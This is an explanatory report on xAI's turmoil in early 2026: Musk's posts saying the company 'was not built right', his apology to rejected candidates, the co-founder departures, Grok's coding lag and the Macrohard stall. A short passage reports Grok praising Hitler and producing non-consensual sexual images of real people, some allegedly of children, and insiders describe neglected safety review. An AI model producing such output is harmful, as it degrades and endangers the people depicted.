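# Musk's admission that xAI "was not built right" and his review of rejected job candidates

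## What was xAI in March 2026?

xAI was an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, founded in March 2023. On 12 March 2026 Musk wrote on the social network X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that a rebuild was under way. The next day he apologised to talented people whom xAI had turned down for jobs, and announced that he and an associate, Baris Akis, were going back through the company's interview records to contact promising candidates again. xAI was then three years old and had belonged to SpaceX for less than six weeks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, counted nine departures among the eleven people who had started it with Musk.

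### Products and rivals

The company's best-known product was Grok, the name of both a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. These are large language models, which learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and write answers piece by piece by repeatedly predicting what comes next. xAI released the first one in November 2023. People could use Grok through its website and app or inside X, and programmers could connect their own software to it.

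The best figures for how many people used Grok come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. SpaceX reported about 550 million monthly users for Grok and X together at the end of March 2026. Only about 117 million of them had used Grok's AI features, up from 89 million three months earlier. The other four-fifths or so used only the social network, so the larger number overstates Grok's reach.

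A month before his post about the rebuild, on 11 February, Musk had told staff that xAI would work in four product areas, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026):

- the Grok chatbot and its voice version;
- coding;
- Imagine, which generates images and video;
- Macrohard, a project to build AI agents that do the office work of a whole company. The name is a joke on Microsoft.

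A coding agent is an AI tool that writes, runs and corrects software with little human help. The two that xAI most needed to match were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Reporters did not always distinguish xAI's coding work from Macrohard. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) treated them as a single project that competed with Codex and Claude Code, on the same day that Musk listed them as separate areas. SpaceX, which was developing Macrohard with Tesla, described it more broadly as a platform that imitates "digital workflows" and would eventually make up a software company operated entirely by AI.

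Google was the third main rival, with its Gemini models. The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* reports that Musk compared Grok with the same three companies when he conceded at a conference that it was behind in coding. xAI also had smaller competitors for particular products. Nolan mentions Character.ai, which competed with Grok's "companions", chatbot characters that people talk to for company.

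### The social network and the data centre

xAI owned two large assets besides its models. One was X, formerly Twitter. It gave Grok a ready-made audience, and it supplied a stream of fresh text, which SpaceX put at roughly 350 million posts a day. (That figure includes interactions with Grok itself, and posts by automated accounts.)

The other was Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, full of specialised chips that train and run AI models. xAI built the first part inside an existing factory building and had it running in 122 days. It then started on a second complex, Colossus II, in Memphis and across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The original site held more than 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks data centres through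 satellite images and company documents, estimated Colossus II's computing power as equal to about 278,000 H100s in January 2026. By June SpaceX was claiming about one gigawatt for the two complexes together, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

xAI was spending far more than it earned. In the first three months of 2026, SpaceX's AI segment, which consists of xAI's operations including X, had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of about $2.5 billion. Its capital spending was $7.7 billion, around three-quarters of SpaceX's total. The company that Musk said "was not built right" had some of the largest computing facilities in the world, and SpaceX was still spending heavily on them.

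### Who owned it

xAI changed shape twice in the year before March 2026, each time in a deal between companies that Musk controlled.

xAI first acquired X in an all-stock deal that took effect on 28 March 2025. X's owners received shares in the merged company instead of cash. Fortune (2026) gives the price as $33 billion, which was X's $45 billion value minus $12 billion of debt. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion.

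Then, on 2 February 2026, SpaceX acquired xAI. This too was an all-stock deal, and it made xAI a wholly owned subsidiary. It valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to people familiar with the matter in Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, a ratio given in Profit's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). At those values they ended up with about a fifth of the combined company. (SpaceX split its shares five for one in May 2026, so the ratio works out at about 0.72 of a share in today's terms.)

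Musk controlled both parties to the merger, so nobody negotiated the $250 billion price at arm's length. SpaceX's accounts treat both mergers as transactions "between entities under common control". An earlier funding round provides a partial check on the price. In January 2026, xAI raised $20 billion from investors at a valuation of about $230 billion, so the merger price was not far above what they had paid. But that round was not wholly independent of Musk either, since $2 billion of the money came from Tesla.

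Musk said the merger was meant to put data centres in orbit, launched by SpaceX and powered by sunlight. Nolan reported that sceptics saw a more immediate benefit, since SpaceX could help provide the huge sums xAI needed for chips, electricity and buildings.

### The eleven co-founders

Musk recruited most of xAI's founding team from leading AI laboratories, above all Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. Jimmy Ba was already well known for co-writing the 2014 paper on Adam, a standard method for adjusting a neural network during training. Ross Nordeen, an exception, had been a technical programme manager on Tesla's self-driving team, according to Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years*. At xAI he reported directly to Musk.

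In the table below, pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of making a language model, when it learns from large amounts of text. A reasoning team works on getting models to go through a problem in steps before they answer. The table draws on the reports already mentioned, Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) for Guodong Zhang, and an organisation chart by Wayt (2025), in *xAI*, for Nordeen.

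| Co-founder | Role | Left xAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Oversaw infrastructure | Mid-2024, for OpenAI | Nolan |
| Christian Szegedy | Researcher, formerly at Google | February 2025 (disputed) | Nolan |
| Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | August 2025 | Nolan; The Next Web |
| Greg Yang | Researcher, formerly at Microsoft | January 2026 | Nolan |
| Tony (Yuhuai) Wu | Led the reasoning team | 9 February 2026 | Nolan |
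| Jimmy Ba | Led research and safety | 10 February 2026 | Nolan |
| Toby Pohlen | Led Macrohard | Between 11 February and 12 March 2026 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Zihang Dai | Researcher | Week of 9 March 2026 | Quiroz-Gutierrez; The Decoder |
| Guodong Zhang | Oversaw image generation | 12 March 2026 | Bloomberg |
| Manuel Kroiss | Led the pretraining team | Late March 2026 | The Next Web |
| Ross Nordeen | Musk's de facto chief of staff | 27 March 2026 | The Next Web; Wayt |

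Some of these dates are uncertain. Wayt, in *Elon Musk's xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent*, puts Szegedy's exit in May 2025, three months later than Nolan and The Next Web do. The Next Web dates Wu's departure to 10 February, a day after Nolan, which a late-night post and a time zone could easily explain. The table gives only a range for Pohlen because he was not among the departures Nolan listed on 11 February but had left by the time of Musk's post about the rebuild. These uncertainties don't affect the overall pattern. Three co-founders left in the company's first two and a half years, and the other eight left in the first three months of 2026, seven of them after the sale to SpaceX. The reported reasons range from Yang's health to tensions over how well Grok's models performed.

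Senior people left xAI too. In November 2025 Wayt described Wu and Zhang, whom Musk had recently promoted, as two of the most important figures at the company, and both had left within four months.

Press reports disagree about whether xAI had eleven co-founders or twelve, almost entirely because some include Musk and others don't. Nolan wrote in February that six of the twelve had left. Those six are the first six in the table, so the twelfth member has to be Musk. Futurism's *Starting Over* counted nine of twelve gone on 12 March, with Kroiss, Nordeen and Musk remaining. Quiroz-Gutierrez excluded Musk and counted nine of eleven gone. These counts are consistent, but The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* mixes the two conventions. It says that Musk launched the company "with 12 co-founders" and that ten of them have since left. It appears to have subtracted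 the two who remained from twelve, which mistakenly counts Musk among the departed.

Kroiss and Nordeen were the only two of the eleven still at xAI on the day of the post about the rebuild. Both had left by the end of the month.

### How many people worked there

Estimates of xAI's staff vary by a factor of about four. A common figure for 2025 is a little over 1,200, while counts based on online profiles are around 5,000. For example, Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at x ai?* (2026) reports 4,657 employees in March 2026.

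The Revelio Labs number probably mixes at least two companies, so it isn't a reliable measure of growth at Musk's company. Revelio's page describes a company that began in 2014 and has its headquarters in New York, which is x.ai, an older, unrelated firm. The page also lists 2,179 employees in 2023, the year Musk started xAI with eleven colleagues.

Even a careful headcount would depend on whom it included. xAI employed large numbers of data annotators, who write and grade sample answers for training Grok. They were its largest division until September 2025, when the company laid off 500 of them. A count could also include data centre workers and, after March 2025, the staff of X. Briefly's *Elon Musk's xAI celebrates nearly 3,000 headcount at Memphis site* quotes the company as saying it employs almost 3,000 people locally. The post is undated, but it refers to more than two years in Memphis,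 where xAI announced its plans in June 2024, so it must come from some months after the rebuild began. It still shows that a company with a fairly small research staff can have thousands of people on its payroll.

The researchers and engineers who built Grok were therefore a minority of any of the larger totals, and many of them came from Google. By August 2025 Wayt had found at least 40 former Google employees whom xAI had hired since its founding. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that about a dozen senior engineers had left in early 2026, before the latest co-founders did. That is a small share of a workforce of 5,000, but a large loss for the group that designs the models, especially when most of the team leaders are leaving too.

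The company kept the name xAI until July 2026, when it became SpaceXAI, and in October 2026 it became SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

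## What exactly did Musk write, and what was he replying to?

Musk made his admission on Thursday 12 March 2026, while answering a compliment in a conversation on X about two people who were joining xAI. He apologised to rejected candidates early the next morning. The posts are 21 and 36 words long, counting account names, and most of the coverage left out the conversation around them.

### The order of events

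On Wednesday 11 March, at a technology conference called the Abundance Summit, Musk conceded that Grok was behind in coding. He said he had arrived late because he had been in a "giant" staff meeting about what xAI needed to do to overtake its competitors in coding. He thought xAI would overtake them, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk says xAI missed talented candidates* (2026).

News broke the next day that xAI had hired two people who might help. Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg were senior leaders at Cursor, a startup that makes an AI tool for writing software. Woo and Wayt reported the move in *XAI Hires Two Senior Leaders From Cursor to Catch Up on Coding*, citing a person with direct knowledge of it. Both men confirmed it in posts on X, according to Business Today's *Amid xAI co-founder exits, Elon Musk poaches key engineers* (2026). The American Bazaar repeated an X user's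 joke that the hires were a "fractional Cursor acquisition", meaning that xAI had in effect bought part of Cursor by hiring some of its leaders.

The account @beffjezos, known for promoting rapid AI development, then praised xAI as an opportunity for talented people. Musk replied that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was therefore being rebuilt "from the foundations up". He added, "Same thing happened with Tesla."

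Reports differ slightly on which post he was answering. The American Bazaar says it was Ginsberg's announcement. Molla, in *Musk says “xAI was not built right” amid executive departures, Cursor hires*, says only that it was a post about the hires, which fits either account. The descriptions are compatible if @beffjezos was commenting on Ginsberg's announcement. In every version, the post was about people joining xAI.

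That is easy to miss because news of departures from xAI also came out on Thursday. Co-founder Guodong Zhang announced that it was his last day, and Bloomberg reported that Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with Zhang, was leaving too. Tangermann's *Elon Musk Says He's Epically Screwed Up at xAI* presents the rebuild post as Musk's response to the departures, as do several other reports. They may well have been on his mind, but he didn't mention them in either post.

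Musk made the admission in reply to someone who had just recommended xAI to talented people. That makes it partly a recruiting pitch, since a company that is starting again has important work to offer newcomers. The context may also explain why he gave so little detail. He was adding a remark to a conversation and may never have intended it as a formal statement about the state of the company.

Musk followed with the apology post on Friday 13 March, in the early hours according to Tangermann. He wrote that over the past few years many talented people "were declined an offer or even an interview" at xAI, and added "My apologies." He said that he and Baris Akis were "going through the company interview history" and getting back in touch with "promising candidates".

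### Two small puzzles about the posts

Musk posted about the rebuild on Thursday 12 March and apologised on Friday 13 March, US time. Electrek's *Musk admits xAI ‘not built right’* (2026), published on the Friday, dates the admission a day late by saying he made it "today". Bloomberg, Business Insider and Tangermann all give Thursday, and Tangermann specifies the afternoon. Time zones could add to the confusion, since late afternoon on Thursday in the United States is already Friday in India, where much of the coverage came from.

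NDTV also conflates the two posts. Its article quotes the rebuild post, refers readers to "the post", and then displays the apology. A reader relying on it could reasonably conclude that Musk wrote both at once.

Musk's second post likely quoted the first, his post about rebuilding xAI, but I can't confirm it. The copies embedded by NDTV and by IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits xAI Was Built Wrong and Announces New Hiring Push* (2026) both end in a shortened web link, which X adds when a post quotes another post, links to a page or includes an image. Neither outlet shows where the link leads.

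If Musk quoted the rebuild post, he was presenting the rejections as part of what had gone wrong at xAI. Otherwise, the connection can only be inferred from timing, because nothing in the apology's wording links it to the rebuild.

### What Musk left open about the rebuild

Musk did not specify what xAI had built wrong. He could have meant Grok's models, the software that trains them, the organisation of the company or the people in it. These faults need different repairs. For example, a company can retrain a model in months without changing its managers.

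The word "foundations" is ambiguous. Musk might have meant the technology, since AI researchers call large general-purpose models such as Grok "foundation models", but the word is also an everyday metaphor. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Dipping Into the Rejected Candidates Pile* took it to mean the founding team, and remarked that little of that team was left.

Molla took the post to mean that xAI trailed Anthropic and OpenAI in coding. Given the subject of the conversation and Musk's remarks on Wednesday, coding was surely part of it. But companies don't normally rebuild entirely because one product is behind, so Musk presumably meant something broader. Other outlets thought he meant how the company was organised. The American Bazaar wrote that Musk had acknowledged flaws in xAI's "early structure", and IBTimes UK that he had admitted it "was not structured correctly". Those interpretations are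 plausible, but the word "structure" came from the reporters, not Musk.

Musk also did not say who was responsible when he wrote that xAI "was not built right." He founded the company and was its chief executive, so he may have been including himself, or he may have been blaming the co-founders, most of whom had left. Gizmodo joked about this under its headline, "We're all trying to find the guy who did this." The line comes from a comedy sketch in which the obvious culprit joins the search for himself.

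Musk described a rebuild that had already started, whereas Bloomberg reported in its headline that he had pledged one. He had reorganised xAI in February and parted ways with some staff, and Business Insider reported that some of the cuts affected Macrohard and the image and video generator. He might have been referring to those changes, to the new hires, or to plans he had not yet made public.

The Next Web counts this as at least the second time Musk had said xAI needed to be rebuilt from its foundations. The post doesn't support that count, because "first time around" implies one earlier attempt at building the company, which makes this the first rebuild.

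The sentence about Tesla is ambiguous too. Musk could have meant that Tesla was badly built at first, that it went through a rebuild, or both. Fortune (2026) read it as describing a similar process at the two companies. Musk gave no dates or details that would let a reader check the comparison, and xAI did not immediately respond to Fortune's questions.

### Whom the apology covered

"Declined an offer" must mean here that xAI refused to make one, although it is usually the candidate who declines. Musk was apologising to people xAI had considered and rejected, and to people it had not even interviewed. He was not talking about those who turned down an offer, although their interviews would presumably be in the same records.

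Musk apologized only for xAI's treatment of "talented people", not of all its applicants. He wrote that there were "many" such mistakes, but he did not say that most of xAI's hiring decisions were wrong, estimate the number of mistakes, or give a reason for them.

Musk promised only that he and Akis would contact "promising candidates". He did not explain how they would decide who was promising, set a deadline, or guarantee anyone a second interview or a job. A talented person whom xAI had wrongly rejected could therefore be covered by the apology but never hear from the company again.

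Musk's planned review may also miss some of the people he apologised to. Read literally, the "interview history" he and Akis were to look through would not include applicants who were refused an interview. Perhaps he used the phrase loosely, for all of xAI's records on applicants. Business Insider's headline describes him as "reopening the résumé stack", which suggests the broader meaning, but Musk did not mention résumés.

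### What the press added

The most consequential error is in Sharma (2026), *Elon Musk is Recontacting Candidates He Previously Rejected*, which reports that Musk admitted to problems of "bureaucracy and middle management" that had stifled innovation. Musk wrote nothing of the kind in either post. The claim may come from Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI developer who had recently complained about the company's "middle managers and busybodies". Gizmodo discussed his complaint in the same article as Musk's posts. However it arose, the error presents a former employee's criticism as an admission by the owner, which would be much stronger evidence about what was wrong at xAI.

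Sharma also writes that Musk was looking for people who had shown "high agency and technical brilliance" and was sifting the records manually, but neither detail comes from the posts.

Musk's apology covered hiring decisions made "over the past few years". xAI was three years old, so this was more or less its entire history, including decisions made long after the founding team was in place. Other reports described the apology more narrowly. NDTV limited it to "the initial recruitment process" and HRKatha to the first round of hiring.

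Akis acquired a different job in almost every account:

- The American Bazaar calls him head of HR.
- IBTimes UK calls him operations chief.
- Sharma and HRKatha call him a talent strategist.
- Tangermann calls him head of talent, and puts the title in square brackets inside Musk's own sentence, where a reader could mistake it for something Musk wrote.

Musk gave only Akis's account name. Business Insider, whose description is the most modest and probably the safest, says Akis worked on the Talent Engineering team, xAI's small recruiting unit of engineers.

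A few of the errors in the coverage are minor. *Elon Musk Admits xAI 'Wasn't Built Right'* (Sherry, 2026) and The Next Web both slightly alter the wording of the rebuild post without changing its meaning. The American Bazaar calls Ginsberg a co-founder of Cursor, whereas Sherry describes him and Milich as product and engineering leads there.

### First reactions

Many of the replies on X were friendly. The American Bazaar quotes one user who thanked Musk for starting again instead of patching, and for not letting "ego get in the way". Another said some of the best hires are people a company overlooked the first time. A reporter selected these from the replies to a man with an enormous following, on a network he owns, so they don't tell us much about what the engineers he hoped to recruit thought.

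Zack Nelson, who runs the YouTube channel JerryRigEverything, was less impressed: "It's that bad eh." Gizmodo suggested that Musk was apologising either because he had recognised that xAI's hiring process was faulty or because he had used up his first choices and was "pleading with the backup options". Only two of the eleven co-founders were left at the time, which gives the second explanation some support. But xAI had just hired two leaders from a startup that, according to Molla, was raising money at a $50 billion valuation, so it could evidently still attract people who had good alternatives.

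Musk's vagueness was also awkward for the people still working at xAI. Because he didn't say what was badly built, engineers who had done good work couldn't tell whether he meant theirs.

Gizmodo doubted that the working environment at xAI would improve, whoever Musk hired, because he would still be in charge. It cited his management style and his interventions to stop Grok from being "woke".

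## What was wrong with xAI?

The only specific fault Musk publicly named at xAI in March 2026 was that Grok was behind its rivals at writing software. Reporters and former employees described many others, including unclear authority, neglected safety and a stalled flagship project. Most of the insiders spoke anonymously, and they disagreed about who was to blame.

### How far behind Grok was

At the Abundance Summit on 11 March, Musk told the host, Peter Diamandis, that xAI was "currently behind on coding", according to the transcript in Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk* (2026). He thought the company would probably overtake its competitors "by the middle of this year". He had already said that its newest model, Grok 4.20, was the best of all at predicting things, and that prediction was "arguably the best metric for intelligence".

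Musk had reason to choose his words carefully because SpaceX was in its "quiet period", the time around a share sale when US rules restrict a company's public statements. He had cited this earlier in the conversation when he declined to discuss SpaceX's orbital data centres. He had nothing to gain by exaggerating a weakness before selling shares, so his concession is credible. His forecast is less trustworthy because he had an obvious interest in sounding optimistic.

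Some coverage overstated Musk's concession. In late March, The Next Web (2026) wrote that he had said xAI's coding tools "simply did not work", but he made no claim that strong in his remarks at the summit or his posts of 12 and 13 March.

Test scores from that month support Musk's narrower statement. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs standard tests on AI models, gave Grok 4.20 a score of 48 on its Intelligence Index. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both scored 57, as The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports. Grok 4.20 scored six points higher than Grok 4 but still trailed both rivals by nine. It did make up the fewest facts of any model tested.

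The Intelligence Index covers many kinds of task, so the nine-point gap doesn't measure coding alone. Design for Online's *Grok 4.20 0309 (Reasoning)* cites a score of 42.2 on the same firm's Coding Index. It also gives 40.9% on Terminal-Bench Hard, in which a model carries out difficult tasks by typing commands into a computer, much as a coding agent does. The same model scored 96.5% on a conversation test and 82.9% on an instruction-following test. The tests differ in difficulty, so these percentages don't prove that coding was Grok's weakest skill. They also don't show how far it trailed Claude or Codex at coding, so the size of that gap is much less certain than its existence.

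The strongest evidence of xAI's problems came from the people with the most reason to use Grok. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were more effective. Some staff at xAI itself were coding with Anthropic's Claude. Bloomberg published this on 22 April, six weeks after Musk's admission, so some of it may describe the weeks in between. But by then xAI had spent months trying to persuade other businesses to code with Grok.

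### Why coding mattered so much

Coding agents can bring in far more money per user than chatbots because they process far more text. AI companies charge programmers by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. For Grok 4.20, xAI charged $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, according to Design for Online. At those prices, a question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 would earn xAI half a cent. A coding agent reads a program's files, makes a change, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again, rereading much of the earlier material at each step. A long job that involved reading two million tokens and writing 100,000 would earn xAI $4.60, about 900 times as much. These quantities are only illustrative, but they show why a company with expensive data centres would want coding customers.

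Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates the market for coding tools at $7.65 billion in 2025, with a projected rise to $22.2 billion by 2030, or about 24% a year. SpaceX's AI segment, including X, was earning money at a rate of about $3.3 billion a year in early 2026. The growth projection looks cautious beside the price investors put on Cursor alone in November 2025, which was $29.3 billion, nearly four times the estimated yearly sales of the entire market.

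How well a company's models code also affects how fast it can improve them. Musk told the summit that "every successive model is built by the one before it", with people gradually doing less of the work. Much of that work is programming, so a company whose model codes poorly gets less help from it in building the next one, unless its engineers use a competitor's product, as some at xAI did.

### Problems beyond coding

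Grok had not caught on with the public as ChatGPT and Gemini had (Curry, 2026, *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures*). Musk was frustrated that people used the "companion" chatbots less than xAI had expected, according to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites. Insiders told Business Insider that he was also unhappy with progress on the image generator and Macrohard (*The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk*).

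Two former employees quoted in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) attributed these disappointments to a common cause. One said xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase", releasing new versions quickly but never producing a clear advance on what OpenAI or Anthropic already had. The other said xAI avoided anything untried: "There's almost zero risky bet." If they were right, the coding gap was one result of a general habit of following competitors.

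Both men also accused xAI of neglecting safety. One called safety "a dead org" and said xAI had let its safety team go and did little to review its models beyond basic filters, such as those for images of child abuse. The other said engineers put changes straight into the live product, and that for a long time no human reviewed them. He blamed Musk, who he believed saw safety as censorship. Field noticed that the organisation chart Musk published in February did not mention a safety team.

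Events gave these accusations some support. In the summer of 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and late that year users posted large numbers of sexual images there that Grok had made of real people without their consent. Some of the images allegedly showed children. Governments around the world began to scrutinise xAI, which said after some delay that it had blocked such requests. Musk did not mention these events in his March posts.

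### Who was in charge?

Complaints about how xAI was run go back at least to the summer of 2025, when several senior executives left. Mike Liberatore, the chief financial officer, left after about three months and later joined OpenAI. Robert Keele, the general counsel, left in August after little more than a year. He wrote that he wanted more time with his two toddlers and that there was "daylight between our worldviews". Linda Yaccarino, who ran X, left in July, and Musk had not replaced her by February 2026.

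Gizmodo's *What's Driving the Turnover at Musk's AI Startup?* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Two of Musk's advisers, Jared Birchall and John Hering, oversaw daily operations while Musk made the final decisions. Several executives left after clashing with the two men. Some felt that xAI had no formal chain of command, and some thought its financial projections were unrealistic. The Journal did not say which executives held these views, so they can't be attributed to Liberatore or Keele. Musk's lawyer, Alex Spiro, disputed the account and called any suggestion of improper finances "false and defamatory".

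The complaint about the chain of command reappeared in February 2026, when one of Field's sources said that xAI often decided what to release in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. He added that leaders disagreed about which features should come first, and that their infighting sometimes delayed the work. Business Insider separately mentions a group chat with Musk and hundreds of engineers. The executives had objected to Musk's advisers, while this source was describing product development, but in both accounts it was hard to tell who had the authority to decide.

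### The reorganisation and the audit

On 11 February Musk divided xAI into four areas, which looked like a remedy for that confusion because it gave each product its own team. He presented the change as a result of success, telling staff that xAI had "reached a certain scale" and needed an organisation to match, according to Briefly's *3 takeaways from Elon Musk's xAI all-hands*. Bloomberg reported that he also told them "what matters is velocity and acceleration". He wrote on X that the change had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". TechCrunch's *xAI lays out interplanetary ambitions in public all-hands* describes the departures as layoffs.

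Three of the four areas in the new arrangement lost their leaders within about a month of the meeting. Guodong Zhang led both Grok Code and Grok Imagine, according to Business Insider, and Toby Pohlen led Macrohard. Both had left by 12 March.

Musk had sent in managers from SpaceX and Tesla, whom the Financial Times called "fixers". According to Babu's (2026) summary of the FT report, *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports*, they audited xAI's work and dismissed several employees whose work they judged inadequate. Business Insider reports dozens of job cuts in the Imagine and Macrohard teams since February. This larger figure probably measures something different, because companies also cut jobs for reasons other than poor work.

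An audit of this kind could find weak engineers, but it was poorly suited to the other problems insiders described. Checking each person's work doesn't show whether anyone has clear authority to settle disputes between teams. The auditors also came from companies Musk ran, so they had little incentive to report that he was part of the trouble. Staff felt the audit made the instability worse, and complained that the upheaval was damaging morale and keeping xAI from reaching its potential.

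### What happened to Macrohard

Macrohard was the most ambitious of the four areas, and Quiroz-Gutierrez called it xAI's biggest bet. It had reportedly been paused by mid-March.

Digital Today gives the fullest account of Macrohard's collapse. Two project leaders quit in February. Pohlen then took over and left after 16 days. Most of the about 20 engineers whose online profiles connected them with Macrohard appear to have quit or changed teams.

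Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the stall to this loss of people, but the project also had technical trouble. More than 600 outside contractors who had been collecting training data for it stopped in February. According to an internal memo, the model had several defects and xAI needed to change how it gathered the data. The company expected the work to resume within two to four weeks but missed that target. The departures can't have caused all of this, since data collection stopped in the same month that the leaders began to leave. Perhaps some of them left because the project was already failing.

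Some of Macrohard's work and computing power then moved to Tesla, which was developing a similar agent called Digital Optimus. Sherwood News reports that Macrohard learned from screenshots and worked step by step, while Tesla's agent processes what is on the screen continuously, as Tesla's driving software does with the view of the road. Sherwood News also mentions an apparent hiring freeze. This seems to conflict with Musk's promise to get back in touch with rejected candidates, though the freeze may have covered only Macrohard.

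### Who was dismissed and who resigned

xAI clearly dismissed some ordinary employees. The position of the co-founders is murkier. Pohlen, for instance, announced his exit himself on 26 February, with thanks to Musk and plans to rest, as reported by Sen (2026), in *Elon Musk's xAI Loses Half Its Founders As Toby Pohlen Steps Down*.

| Co-founder | Type of exit | Reported circumstances | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
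| Kyle Kosic | Resignation | Took a job at OpenAI | Nolan |
| Christian Szegedy | Unclear | No reason given | Nolan |
| Igor Babuschkin | Resignation | Started a venture capital firm | Nolan |
| Greg Yang | Resignation | Ill health | Nolan |
| Tony Wu | Announced it himself | Role had narrowed | Field; Business Insider |
| Jimmy Ba | Announced it himself | Role had narrowed | Field; Business Insider |
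| Toby Pohlen | Announced it himself | Planned to rest | Sen |
| Zihang Dai | Disputed | Left during the dispute over coding | Babu; Curry |
| Guodong Zhang | Pushed out, by his own reported account | Lost his main duties | Babu |
| Manuel Kroiss | Unclear | No reason given | Business Insider |
| Ross Nordeen | Unclear, possibly a dismissal | Abruptly lost access to company systems | Business Insider |

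Zhang's case comes closest to a documented dismissal. According to two people familiar with the decision, he told colleagues he was leaving because he had taken the blame for the coding product and Musk had relieved him of his main duties. Curry describes Zhang's and Dai's exits as resignations, but according to the headline on Babu's article, Musk ousted them. Both descriptions may be fair for Zhang, since he left after losing his main duties.

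Nordeen's sudden loss of access suggests he was dismissed, but companies often cut off senior people as soon as they resign. Business Insider reports that Musk later appeared to suggest in a post on X that the co-founders had been fired. That can't be true of all eleven, since Yang was ill and Kosic had left long before the rebuild.

### Had xAI outgrown its founders?

At the February meeting, Musk explained the departures as a natural result of growth. Certain people do well at a young company, he argued, but fit in less well as it matures. This explanation has some merit. Babuschkin left to start a firm, and so did several less senior employees. One of them, Vahid Kazemi, wrote that all AI laboratories were "building the exact same thing, and it's boring". People who enjoy small companies might well have wanted to leave when xAI became a division of SpaceX.

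In February, Musk described xAI as so successful that it had outgrown some of its builders. But Kosic and Liberatore both moved to OpenAI, a larger and more mature company, and Zhang reportedly lost his duties over a disappointing product, which has little to do with the company's age. Musk's explanation also fits badly with his statement in March that xAI "was not built right", which faults either those builders or Musk himself. If the foundations were bad, the early-stage people had failed at the work that was supposed to suit them.

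### Burnout and upheaval

Current and former staff said researchers kept leaving because Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands had burned them out or because rivals had offered them more, according to the Financial Times report that Babu summarises. The Next Web wrote on 28 March that Meta had reportedly offered some top researchers as much as $300 million over four years.

Burnout probably explains some of the exits, and Pohlen's wish to rest is consistent with it, but it doesn't explain their timing very well. Musk's demands were presumably heavy from the start, yet most of the co-founders left in early 2026. The merger, the reorganisation and the audit fit those dates better, because all three fell within about six weeks. The merger may also have made leaving easier. Field points out that it gave employees with xAI shares a stake in SpaceX, and so more means to finance their own ideas.

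Exhaustion is also a weak explanation for the state of the product. Losing experienced people must have slowed work on Grok, but the Financial Times reported that Musk also removed people because the coding product was already behind.

### Did managers hide the problems from Musk?

Benjamin De Kraker, who had worked on xAI's human data team, blamed the layers of management below Musk. "Some of us tried to alert you that there were problems, chief," he wrote in reply to the apology post, Sherry reports. He suspected that managers had hidden many of xAI's basic faults from Musk "until very recently".

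He offered his own experience as evidence. After he asked his followers on X how to improve Grok, he woke to a threatening email from his main supervisor telling him never to do it again. He wrote that management also suspended his X account. AI Scroll's *Half of xAI's Co-Founders Have Left as Internal Exposures Reveal Grok's Crisis* dates the dispute to February 2025 and adds that he resigned after xAI ordered him to delete a post that ranked Grok 3 on coding.

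This shows that a supervisor disliked public discussion of Grok's weaknesses, but not that anyone kept them from Musk, which De Kraker presented as a suspicion. If AI Scroll's date is right, De Kraker had also been gone for about a year and had no direct knowledge of the months before the rebuild.

His description of a company full of middle managers seems to contradict the executives who saw no formal chain of command, but both could be accurate about different parts of xAI. The human data team handled the many annotators, who needed supervisors, whereas hundreds of engineers shared a chat group with Musk, where it would have been difficult to hide much from him. Musk also knew by February that several products were disappointing.

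A later lawsuit gives De Kraker some support. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that he repeatedly warned his supervisors that the company was neglecting Grok's safety. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). If that is true, at least one warning failed to reach xAI's leaders. But Field's second source said that Musk wanted the model to be "more unhinged", so he may have known about the safety objections and disagreed with them.

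### Was Musk himself the cause?

Some insiders and journalists thought the problem was Musk. "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants," Field's second source said. Wayt wrote in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover* that across Musk's companies, when he concentrates on a problem, he tends to fire people or make them so miserable that they quit. The insiders quoted by The Next Web blamed both burnout and his management style, which are hard to separate because his demands wore people out.

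This explanation accounts for more of the evidence than the others. Musk made the final decisions, took part in the chat where xAI chose what to release, drew up the February structure and sent in the auditors. If managers did conceal bad news, a workplace where people survived by "shutting up" would have encouraged them to. Its main weakness is that much of the testimony comes from anonymous former employees, and people who were content at xAI had less reason to call a reporter.

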